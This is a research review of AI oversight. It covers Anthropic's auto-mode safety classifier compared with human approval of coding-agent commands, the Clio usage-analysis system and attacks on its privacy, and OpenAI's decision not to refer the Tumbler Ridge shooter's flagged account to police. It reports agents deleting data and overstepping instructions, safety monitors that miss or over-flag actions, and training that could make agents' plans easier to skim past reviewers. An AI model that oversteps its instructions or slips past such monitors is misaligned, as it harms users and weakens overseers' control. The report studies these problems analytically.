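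To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it did no harm. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change.

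Anthropic's counts of the disagreements make it possible to reconstruct all four outcomes:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how much a person clicking through prompts would add as a second check. The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed.

This is strong evidence that people miss dangerous commands in a long run of prompts, and it agrees with the laboratory evidence on missed errors in medicine. It is weaker evidence of how developers behave at work, because the testers had no project of their own to lose and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands either side refused in the experiment. The company also has a commercial interest in the result,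 since it reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more finished code changes.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people who did not work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond its instructions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those 7. This figure is not directly comparable with the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, because Yan's participants saw few prompts, all in plain language, and the oversteps were mostly mild, such as buying travel insurance for $12. But it suggests that the testers' low rate partly reflects the number and form of the prompts they saw. Even so, 12 of the 34 people who had to approve every action let the assistant permanently delete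 an old timesheet.

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the scale of deleting records from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. The sample also cannot show how common serious harm is overall, because it included only flagged sessions.

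The classifier also makes errors. In Anthropic's tests of an earlier version, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. At those rates, if an agent took 10,000 actions and ten were dangerous, the classifier would stop about eight of the ten. It would also block about 40 harmless actions, and the agent would usually have to retry after each block. People who refused 13.6% of the dangerous actions would stop one or two. Someone who reviewed every action carefully might do better than the classifier, and Anthropic concedes that for such a person auto mode is "arguably a regression". Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

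### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that people are bad at approving agents' actions, but conclude that developers should take the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's capability. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because extended use of AI systems wears down the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires, and that the way companies now build and deploy agents makes this worse. Users have to get their own work done while judging the safety of each step, keeping track of the agent's plan and reading more text than anyone could absorb, which predictably leads to approval fatigue.

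The argument builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's work on factories and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that designers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave those operators to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operators get less practice and their skills fade, yet they must step in when something abnormal happens, which takes more skill than usual. They also lack a feel for the current state of the process, which manual operators used to build up by arriving 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Because operators get less practice as automation improves, the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

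Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. Those of her day had learned the work by doing it manually, and automated plants relied on that experience. Software development may have a similar problem. Most developers who now supervise agents learned to program without them, but beginners may never acquire the knowledge they would need to spot a mistake. Salerno and colleagues cite some early evidence, a study by Balepur and colleagues in which students with coding agents did better on their initial tasks but understood the code less well.

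Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This shortcut is reasonable if the tests are good, but a test covers only what its writer thought to check.

Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that was absent from the factories Bainbridge described. Companies often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their models. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training on those approvals may produce agents whose plans are smoothly written and easy to skim, which would encourage users to check them even less carefully.

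They propose remedies for both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Developers could add deliberate friction at important moments, for example by asking users to record their own view before seeing the agent's proposal, or to name the assumption behind their approval. An agent could finish a coherent piece of work and show all its changes together, so that the user judges them as a whole. Employers could require breaks, rotate people between tasks with and without AI, and have them practise regularly without it. Bainbridge proposed similar practice for plant operators, through either a short period of hands-on control in each shift or time on a simulator.

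Some of these proposals have drawbacks. Asking reviewers for a judgement first is cognitive forcing, which had mixed results in medicine. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors, as Neely does for physicians, and Anthropic did essentially this to its testers. But Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system if someone artificially raises its failure rate, and Mitchell and colleagues note that measuring reviewers this way is a form of workplace surveillance.

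The evidence for lasting damage to skill is also thinner than the evidence for fatigue. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers happened within a session, so it reflects tiredness or habit, which a break might cure. Much of the other evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite is self-reported or concerns different work, such as writing essays. Critics say that the effects are modest and that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while it is still working.

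### What remains of human control

Anthropic and its critics agree that asking a person to approve every action protects people poorly. Both want to reserve human attention for the decisions that need it, and both accept automatic checks. Bainbridge also accepted them, arguing that nobody can watch for rare abnormalities for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it. The case for the classifier is good for this narrow task, because it is being compared with real reviewers rather than ideal ones.

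Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and that regulators should not require approval of every action. Mitchell and colleagues reply, in effect, that being able to intervene is a skill people lose when they don't use it. Anthropic's own advice depends on that skill, because a developer who lets the classifier handle ordinary actions must still review the high-stakes ones, which are rare and difficult. Neither side has measured how well developers review those actions after a year in auto mode, which would do more to settle the disagreement than another comparison of approval clicks.

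When a model approves the agent's actions, the user exercises control at other points in the work. The wording of the user's request matters more, because the classifier uses it to decide what the user has authorised. Users can approve a plan, stop the agent while it runs, and inspect or undo most code changes afterwards. They can also set rules that always block certain actions or always require a prompt. Such rules resemble the oversight by advance instruction that Baum and colleagues propose, but people may be reluctant to commit themselves in advance. In Yan's experiment, another group set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about.

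Auto mode has weakened one safeguard, the agent's own pauses to ask questions. In February, Anthropic described these pauses as an important kind of oversight. Claude Code stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. This saves time but removes some of the occasions when a user would have noticed a misunderstanding.

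Anthropic keeps much of the remaining control because it writes the classifier's standard rules, chooses the default and tests the result. A user who never sees the allowed actions cannot tell whether the classifier has begun to miss more dangerous ones. Bainbridge raised the same problem about alarms, since someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Noticing such a failure with a coding agent would require a record of what the agent did and someone to examine it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58% wanted such a record, but only 20% of the developers whom Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

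## Anthropic's aggregate analysis of how people use Claude

Companies that run popular chatbots have far more records of what their systems did than people can read. A full-time reader would need about eight years to read a million conversations at one minute each. For *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) sampled that many from just eight days of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot. Their other reasons for not relying on human readers were that people share sensitive personal and business information with chatbots, and that the work would be repetitive and sometimes distressing.

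Tests before release miss some problems because testers can only look for those they have thought of. People use general-purpose chatbots for tasks as different as debugging code and interpreting dreams, and some misuse them in ways that nobody predicted. Anthropic therefore built Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Claude models read users' conversations, and the company's researchers see only descriptions of large groups of them.

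### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Dana owns a bakery with 12 employees in a small town. She tells Claude the bakery's name, says the oven has broken, and asks for a letter to her landlord requesting two more months to pay the rent. If her conversation is in the sample, it goes through five steps.

1. Anthropic's staff write questions to put to every conversation. A program answers the simple ones, such as how many messages Dana sent. A small Claude model answers the others in a sentence or two, under instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Asked what the user wanted, it might write "a letter asking a commercial landlord for more time to pay rent".
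2. Another model turns this answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the answers into groups of near neighbours. Dana's might join requests for letters to banks and suppliers.
3. The system drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. The second condition matters because one person could fill a group alone by asking for the same thing many times.
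4. A larger Claude model reads a sample of answers from the group, along with similar answers from outside it, and writes a name and a two-sentence description. The name might be "Draft letters asking creditors for more time to pay". The model also files the group under a broader heading, such as business correspondence.
5. A final model rates how private the description is, from 1 if it could identify a person to 5 if it identifies nobody. If the bakery's name had survived this far, the description should get a 2, and the system would delete the group.

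An analyst would see the group's name, description and size, and could check how many of its conversations were in Spanish. They would not see Dana's letter or learn whether her landlord agreed. At 2024 prices, processing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

### How well it sorts conversations

To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known subjects, and checked whether Clio filed them under the right subject. It was right for 94% of them, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also made the test conversations worse.

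Staff also compared 200 real conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most mistakes came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the topics. In a separate check of how Clio grouped conversations, about 3% did not clearly belong in the group Clio had put them in.

These are good results for sorting conversations by topic, but the grouping tests did not check whether Claude can reliably judge a user's mood or its own conduct.

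### Uses for safety

Tamkin and colleagues describe three ways in which Anthropic has used Clio to make its systems safer. The first is to find coordinated abuse that no single conversation would reveal. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules individually, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together to produce spam, and removed them. Staff also used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude.

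Anthropic also uses Clio when it does not know what to look for. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on conversations in which Claude used this ability. It also ran Clio on conversations about American politics in the months before that year's elections. Most of the election-related activity it then removed was general campaign work, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

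The third use is to check the classifiers that Anthropic uses to flag harmful conversations. Staff had Claude rate how concerning each conversation in a sample was, then looked for groups where these ratings differed from the classifiers' results. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their résumés and *Dungeons & Dragons* players discussing combat statistics. They had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text. This comparison cannot reveal mistakes that Claude and the classifiers share.

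For safety work, Anthropic switches off the removal of small groups and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts, and designated reviewers can read flagged conversations. The strict privacy protections therefore cover Anthropic's research with the tool but not its safety work. Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically on the basis of a group.

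Even without the size limits, Clio is poor at finding a single case of extreme misuse, which is better left to systems that flag individual accounts. It also cannot prove that a kind of misuse is absent.

### Customers outside the picture

The published 2024 results cover only individuals with free or Pro accounts. They exclude Team and Enterprise plans, organisations whose agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data, and everyone who uses Claude through the API, which lets developers build it into their own software. Anthropic ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations but kept those results internal. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) later added API traffic to the company's published data on work tasks.

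The omission matters for people who are affected by an AI system without using it. An employer that sorted applicants with Claude, or a bank that assessed borrowers with it, would probably use the API or a business plan. A study of individual accounts therefore reveals much less about how organisations use the model on other people than about how individuals use it for themselves.

### The pilot with outside researchers

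Until 2026, outsiders could either read the analyses that AI companies chose to publish or study public collections of conversations, which lean towards casual use. In August, Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot in which three outside teams used Claude usage data to research their own questions. The teams came from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The data again excluded business and API customers.

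According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the teams chose their research questions, and Anthropic's staff helped phrase them so that the tool could answer them. The teams then tried the questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, before Anthropic ran them on its own data. The teams received descriptions and counts from Anthropic, but not the conversations themselves.

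Anthropic could review the results on four grounds: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The teams could otherwise publish findings that embarrassed the company. Staff read every group description before handing it over, and withheld some that explained how users got around Claude's safeguards.

| Team | Data | Groups redacted or removed | Share of conversations in those groups |
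|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Claude.ai | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | Claude.ai | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | Claude Code | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures exclude one question. Anthropic withheld all the results for that question because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had made the descriptions misleading. Anthropic told the teams why it had changed or removed each group, and it has published the data the teams received.

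The Stanford team found that people gave Claude consequential work (work that affects others or is hard to undo) in over half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the person set the direction and Claude assisted, and people usually adapted what Claude wrote instead of using it word for word. Friction was common but often useful, because it made people clarify what they wanted.

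The other two teams had only early results in August. Oxford researchers found that people were more positive when Claude was warm, and pushed back when it refused or disagreed. They also found that patterns of absorption, frustration and enjoyment resembled those in a separate study of ordinary web browsing. METR compared how long programming tasks took with Claude to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Newer models appeared to save more time. METR also found that Claude's estimates correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers.

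### Descriptions that overstate problems

Anthropic warned the teams that the tool's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". One reason is that the instructions for naming groups favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps staff who are looking for abuse, but it makes ordinary conversations sound worse than they were. Claude also tends to name a problem when asked for one, however small. The tool can describe sound legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy".

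The wording of a question can make this worse. If a researcher asked what went wrong in each conversation, Claude would have to find a fault in its letter for Dana even if the letter was fine. Thousands of such answers would form groups that appeared to show widespread failure. Anthropic advises researchers to let Claude answer "nothing notable", and not to use the descriptions to estimate how common a harm is. Two runs on the same data will produce different groups. Each conversation can also go into only one group, even if it covers several topics. About 10% of conversations on Claude.ai do. Anthropic recommends questions with fixed answers for measuring how common something is.

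These warnings apply to the teams' findings. Calling a task "consequential" is a judgement about the task, not its topic, so the 94% accuracy figure is little guide to the reliability of Stanford's result. The Oxford team relied on Claude to describe both how people felt and how Claude behaved. Some of the correlation between the two could come from how Claude interprets conversations, and a correlation cannot show which influenced the other. The findings are useful first estimates, but they need checking against conversations that a person can read.

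That check is difficult. Anthropic's own researchers refine their questions over several weeks, but the outside studies would have been unworkable if every change had required another privacy review. The teams refined their questions on WildChat instead, because they could read its conversations. But some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data, because people use Claude differently.

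### The privacy dispute

Anthropic's original evidence on privacy came from 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final group descriptions. The auditor was a Claude model, although it had correctly judged 98% of a difficult test set.

For the pilot, Anthropic also asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data it was about to publish. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. They could not identify any user, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a breach, since it exposed no person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

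In *Cliopatra*, a paper for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered the medical history from up to 65% of synthetic medical chats on a local copy of the system. They argue that the Imperial College audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic had asked the auditors to consider an outsider who sees only what the company publishes, and had judged stronger attacks possible but impractical. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an audit is most informative when it assumes an attacker stronger than the most practical one, especially now that Anthropic plans to admit more researchers.

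The two results are compatible because they concern different attackers and different data. The audit is reassuring about the risk from someone who reads the published descriptions, while the paper shows that the protections can fail under other conditions. The paper does not show that anyone has extracted a real user's information. When Annamalai and colleagues reported the problem, Anthropic questioned how feasible the attack was but acknowledged the risk, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access.

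### What a formal guarantee would add

Clio's protections depend on language models following instructions to leave things out. Differential privacy instead puts a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what is published. Let *x* and *x′* be two sets of conversations that are identical except that one includes Dana's and the other does not. A process *M* is differentially private if, for every possible set of outputs *E*,

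Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values being stricter, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. Suppose that, without Dana's conversation, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the published descriptions mention a bakery that is behind on its rent. Including her conversation can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in 1,000 if ε is 1, or about 55 in 1,000 if ε is 4, plus δ in either case. The limit holds whatever else an attacker knows and however the language models behave.

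*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system like Clio with this guarantee. The system adds random noise when it forms the groups and counts their members. A language model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model writes the description from the most common keywords, without access to any conversation. For Dana's group, the keywords might be "letter", "rent" and "payment". The bakery's name could not appear unless it was on the list.

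Formal privacy protection makes the results less detailed. At its loosest privacy setting, Liu and colleagues' system covered 72% of the topics found by a version without formal privacy. At the strictest setting, coverage was 8%, and the number of groups had fallen from about 3,700 to 300. Even that setting was not especially strict, with a total ε of at least 4. An AI judge still rated the private descriptions as better more often than not, but a clear description of a common topic doesn't help someone looking for a new kind of misuse. Liu and colleagues could not tell which topics had disappeared. According to Annamalai and colleagues, the losses from differential privacy are often greatest for unusual cases and under-represented groups.

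Urania's guarantee also covers each conversation separately rather than each person. If Dana had ten conversations in the sample, each with an ε of 1, the guarantee for all ten together would only be as strong as an ε of 10, which allows a 22,000-fold increase in probability. The guarantee applies only to published results, so it would not limit what a company's staff could see in the original data.

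Annamalai and colleagues favour formal guarantees but accept that it is not yet known whether such guarantees can work at scale. Peter Kairouz of Google Research, one of Annamalai's co-authors, also co-wrote the *Urania* paper. For now, differential privacy looks better suited to publishing broad trends than to finding unfamiliar risks. A company could use it for the data it publishes while giving a few outside auditors more detail under strict controls.

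### Who decides what is measured

Privacy protections leave open who controls what the public learns about AI use. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* (*MIT Technology Review*), Guo reports that AI researchers believe companies release only the data they want people to see. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," says Anka Reuel of Stanford. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that the companies best placed to monitor the risks of deployed AI have financial and reputational reasons to play those risks down.

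A company can influence what readers conclude without publishing anything false, because it chooses the subject, the questions and the customers to include. For *How scientists use Claude* (2026), Anthropic analysed 207,000 research sessions to learn how scientists use its product and how AI could speed up discovery. Those are reasonable questions, but Anthropic chose them, as it did in its studies of permission prompts. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes the related complaint that only researchers at the leading AI companies can see detailed conversation data, so others cannot properly validate their results.

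The pilot partly answers this criticism. Outsiders chose the questions, and Anthropic says these outsiders pursued research its own staff would not have thought to design. But Anthropic picked the teams, partly because it already knew and trusted them. It also drew the samples, ran the analyses and had the final say on what to share. An outsider cannot tell from the published data whether the sample was fair or a redaction was necessary.

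Access that depends on a company's goodwill can also end. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) reports that most social media companies gave researchers extensive data until the mid-2010s, then restricted access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who had collected data without its permission. Researchers who received data from the companies could not independently check it.

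*Grounding AI Policy* (2024), a report by the American non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, considers two routes besides direct sharing by companies: transparency reports and data donations by users. Donations are the most independent of the three. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 2,626 paid American volunteers, which contain more than 1.1 million prompts. Reuel and her colleagues have combined seven existing datasets into a public AI Observatory, with 24,521 conversations from about 5,000 consenting users. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead collects 142,808 conversations that people had shared through public links.

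Researchers can read these conversations and check their own classifications, which the pilot teams could not do with Claude data. But volunteers may differ from other users, and people may share a chat because it is unusually funny or impressive. A mismatch with a company's figures therefore doesn't prove that the company has hidden something. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on two public datasets and found many requests for image-generation prompts in one and many attempts to test a model's limits in the other, neither of which was typical of Claude.ai.

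A stronger check would be to let an independent auditor draw the sample and run the questions inside Anthropic's secure systems. The auditor could test whether a different sample or wording changed the result, without releasing anyone's conversations. Outside teams can publish problems they find, but even with this check, Anthropic would decide whether to fix them. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page, the team's findings lead to changes in Claude's behaviour, new evaluations and product improvements.

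## OpenAI's handling of a flagged account before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

To find one dangerous person among millions of users, a company has to monitor individual accounts and have staff read the conversations that aggregate analysis hides. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does this. In June 2025 its automated system flagged an account, human reviewers examined it, and OpenAI banned the user without telling the police. On 10 February 2026 that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, Canada. The dispute since then has mainly been about what a company should do once it finds a warning sign.

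### What OpenAI has confirmed and what others report

OpenAI confirmed the main events in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, sixteen days after the shooting. According to O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, the reviewers found that the user had broken OpenAI's rules, and the company closed the account. The reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for referring the account to the police.

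O'Leary also disclosed that the shooter had used a second account. OpenAI discovered it only after the shooter's name became public, and then shared it with the police. The company already had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it had not caught her.

The 18-year-old shooter killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, as Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*.

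Press reports add two things that OpenAI's letter does not mention. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff wanted to alert the police after the ban and that the company decided against it, according to *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026). In September, Mark Follman of *Mother Jones* published the first account of what the shooter had written, after reading large parts of her chat history. He described discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing, and talk of becoming notorious. ChatGPT refused some of her requests and answered others. Follman could not find out whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged the second account, because the company declined to answer his questions.

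Victims and their families have accused OpenAI in court of negligence for failing to report the account, and of aiding and abetting the shooter. OpenAI disputes these claims, and the litigation is at an early stage.

### From an automated flag to the police

Usually only the user sees a ChatGPT conversation, so OpenAI cannot depend on bystanders to report threats as a social network can. OpenAI does accept reports from outsiders, but according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), it relies on software to find worrying activity among its many users. The software includes classifiers, blocklists, models that reason about a conversation, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known prohibited files.

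When the software flags an account, a trained reviewer looks at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. For example, if a user describes a shooting in a school corridor but the rest of the conversation is about chapters and characters, the reviewer can dismiss the flag. If the user has spent weeks describing a grievance against a real school, the reviewer can have the account banned, escalate the case, or both.

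When OpenAI bans a user, it may also ban their other accounts, and it tries to stop them from opening new ones. If a case is escalated, staff investigate it for longer and assess the overall risk against set criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It tells no one but the user about most bans, including those for violence.

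A banned user can appeal by email or through customer support. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, it may explain its reasons, may reassess the case, and will reverse the ban if the appeal succeeds. OpenAI offers no outside review, which European law provides for some decisions by online platforms. It also describes no way to contest a referral to the police. Someone reported by mistake may first learn of the report when an officer arrives.

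### Why almost all flagged accounts are harmless

OpenAI's descriptions of this procedure include no error rates, but a hypothetical example shows why it needs human reviewers. Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people planning serious violence. Suppose also that a detector flags 99% of the dangerous accounts and 0.1% of the others.

The detector finds 99 of the 100 dangerous accounts. It also flags 0.1% of the 99,999,900 harmless ones, which is about 100,000. The probability that a flagged account is dangerous is therefore

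P(dangerous | flagged) = 99 ÷ (99 + 100,000) ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. The detector rarely makes a mistake about any one harmless account, but there are a million harmless accounts for every dangerous one. For half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless account in a million.

Sending the police to all 100,099 people would be indefensible, so someone has to read the conversations first. At ten minutes each, this would take about 16,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for eight people, which a large company can afford. Keeping reviewers alert is harder, because one who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.9% of the time but miss every dangerous user. Developers who approve a coding agent's commands face a similar problem, since nearly everything they see is harmless.

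The reviewers also need a rule for when to tell the police. The next figures, also invented, compare a strict rule with a looser one.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous flagged accounts referred | 60% | 90% |
| Share of harmless flagged accounts referred | 0.1% | 2% |
| Dangerous people referred | 59 | 89 |
| Harmless people referred | 100 | 2,000 |
| Chance that a referred person is dangerous | 37% | 4% |

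With the lower threshold, the police learn of 30 more dangerous people and 1,900 more harmless ones, or about 64 harmless people for each additional dangerous one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the police do next. If they begin by checking their records and making a phone call, a chance to prevent a massacre may justify 64 needless checks. Sending armed officers to each person's home is much harder to justify.

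Under the strict threshold, the detector misses 1 dangerous account, and the reviewers see another 40 but do not refer them. The shooter's first account resembles those 40. The software flagged it and people reviewed it, but OpenAI did not refer it to the police because it did not meet the company's threshold for referral.

### The threshold before and after the shooting

OpenAI has described its threshold several times, including before the shooting in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement it published two months after the ban.

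| Date | When OpenAI would tell the police |
|---|---|
| June 2025, as O'Leary later described it | Reviewers find credible and imminent planning |
| August 2025 | Reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others; OpenAI "may" then refer the case |
| February 2026 | There may be a risk of imminent violence, even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing |
| April 2026 | Conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk, with the same flexibility about target, means and timing |

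The main change is that reviewers no longer need to see the outline of a plan, though they still need signs that violence is credible and close. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account today.

This is good evidence that the decision rule, not the detector, kept the first account from being reported to the police. But OpenAI already knew what the user had done when it made the statement, and it was addressing a government that was demanding action. Nobody outside the company can tell how reviewers would apply the new criteria to a similar account whose owner had not yet hurt anyone. The new wording also leaves more to reviewers' judgement. They can check whether a user has named a target and a date, but "potential risk" could describe many angry or troubled people.

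O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts "several months ago" to help refine its criteria, so this work began before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in use by then, reviewing accounts banned under the old ones might have led OpenAI to report this user in time. O'Leary did not mention such a review in the letter. Reviewing old decisions after a rule changes is a job for the systemic layer of oversight, because a reviewer who handles new flags has no reason to return to a closed case.

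Detection may also have failed after the ban, which ended both the user's access to one account and OpenAI's view of what she was writing there. She opened another account, which the company did not connect to her until after the shooting. O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban, with priority for those who pose the highest risk. She also promised periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds and direct contacts with Canadian police.

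### Whether a company should warn the police

One reason to refer a flagged account to the police is that they can find out things a reviewer cannot. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's reviewers could see what the user wrote and did on the service. The police, who did not receive the case, could have checked whether she had access to guns or whether anyone else had raised concerns about her. Similarly, child-welfare workers in Allegheny County were able to correct faulty risk scores because they had information that the scoring tool lacked.

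A report to the police might still have changed nothing, because they might have decided that they had no grounds to act, or visited and found nothing. OpenAI has asked for the lawsuits to move to Canada, arguing that the shooting also involves local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

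OpenAI denies that it had a legal duty to report her. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), the company argues that it does not have the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. This distinction has some merit, because a therapist knows the patient and can ask questions, while a reviewer reads the messages of a stranger who may be lying, joking or writing fiction. But OpenAI's staff examined this user's account specifically to decide whether to call the police. Even if the company had no legal duty to report her, it may have made the wrong decision.

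Privacy is the main argument against reporting more people. In August 2025 OpenAI gave the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. Monitoring for violence reduces privacy even before any referral, because software scans the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong and strangers read some of them. In the invented example, reviewers would read the conversations of about 100,000 harmless people. A referral reveals a person's private thoughts to the state. If the suspicion is mistaken, a police visit may frighten someone who is already unwell.

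Fear of being reported to the police may also stop people from seeking help. Someone troubled by violent thoughts might tell a chatbot what they would not tell a relative, and the chatbot can then encourage them to see a professional. If they expect the police to find out, they may say nothing, and OpenAI would lose the warning sign too. It is unclear how many people a lower reporting threshold would deter from confiding in a chatbot. OpenAI says ChatGPT recommended professional help to the shooter more than 500 times, so such advice is not enough for everyone, but we cannot judge from one case how often it works.

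A company that fails to report a future killer faces lawsuits and scrutiny from ministers, while a needless police visit seldom makes the news. Public pressure after a shooting therefore tends to make companies lower their thresholds for referring users to police, even if the additional referrals do more harm than good.

OpenAI has options between banning a user and calling the police. It can notify parents who have linked their account to their teenager's when it detects possible signs of acute distress. In April it announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact who could receive notifications. These measures are mainly for people who may harm themselves, and would be harder to use for threats against others, since the person notified might be the intended victim, as the shooter's mother was here.

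### The lawsuits

Families of victims filed seven lawsuits in federal court in northern California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Another 30 plaintiffs, including teachers and students who had been at the school, sued in early September. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed the new lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, the province sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

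OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. In early December a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the shooter's conversations confidential and ordered their release with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). On 7 December the company asked for the cases to be dismissed, arguing that it had no duty to warn.

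In the same filing, OpenAI accused the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively and said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times, as Bot Mutiny reports. The refusals support OpenAI's claim that the chatbot often behaved cautiously, but so many refusals are also a warning sign, and the number does not show whether any of them led to a human review. The released records may help answer that question and show how much the reviewers could have known in June 2025.

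### Canada's proposed law

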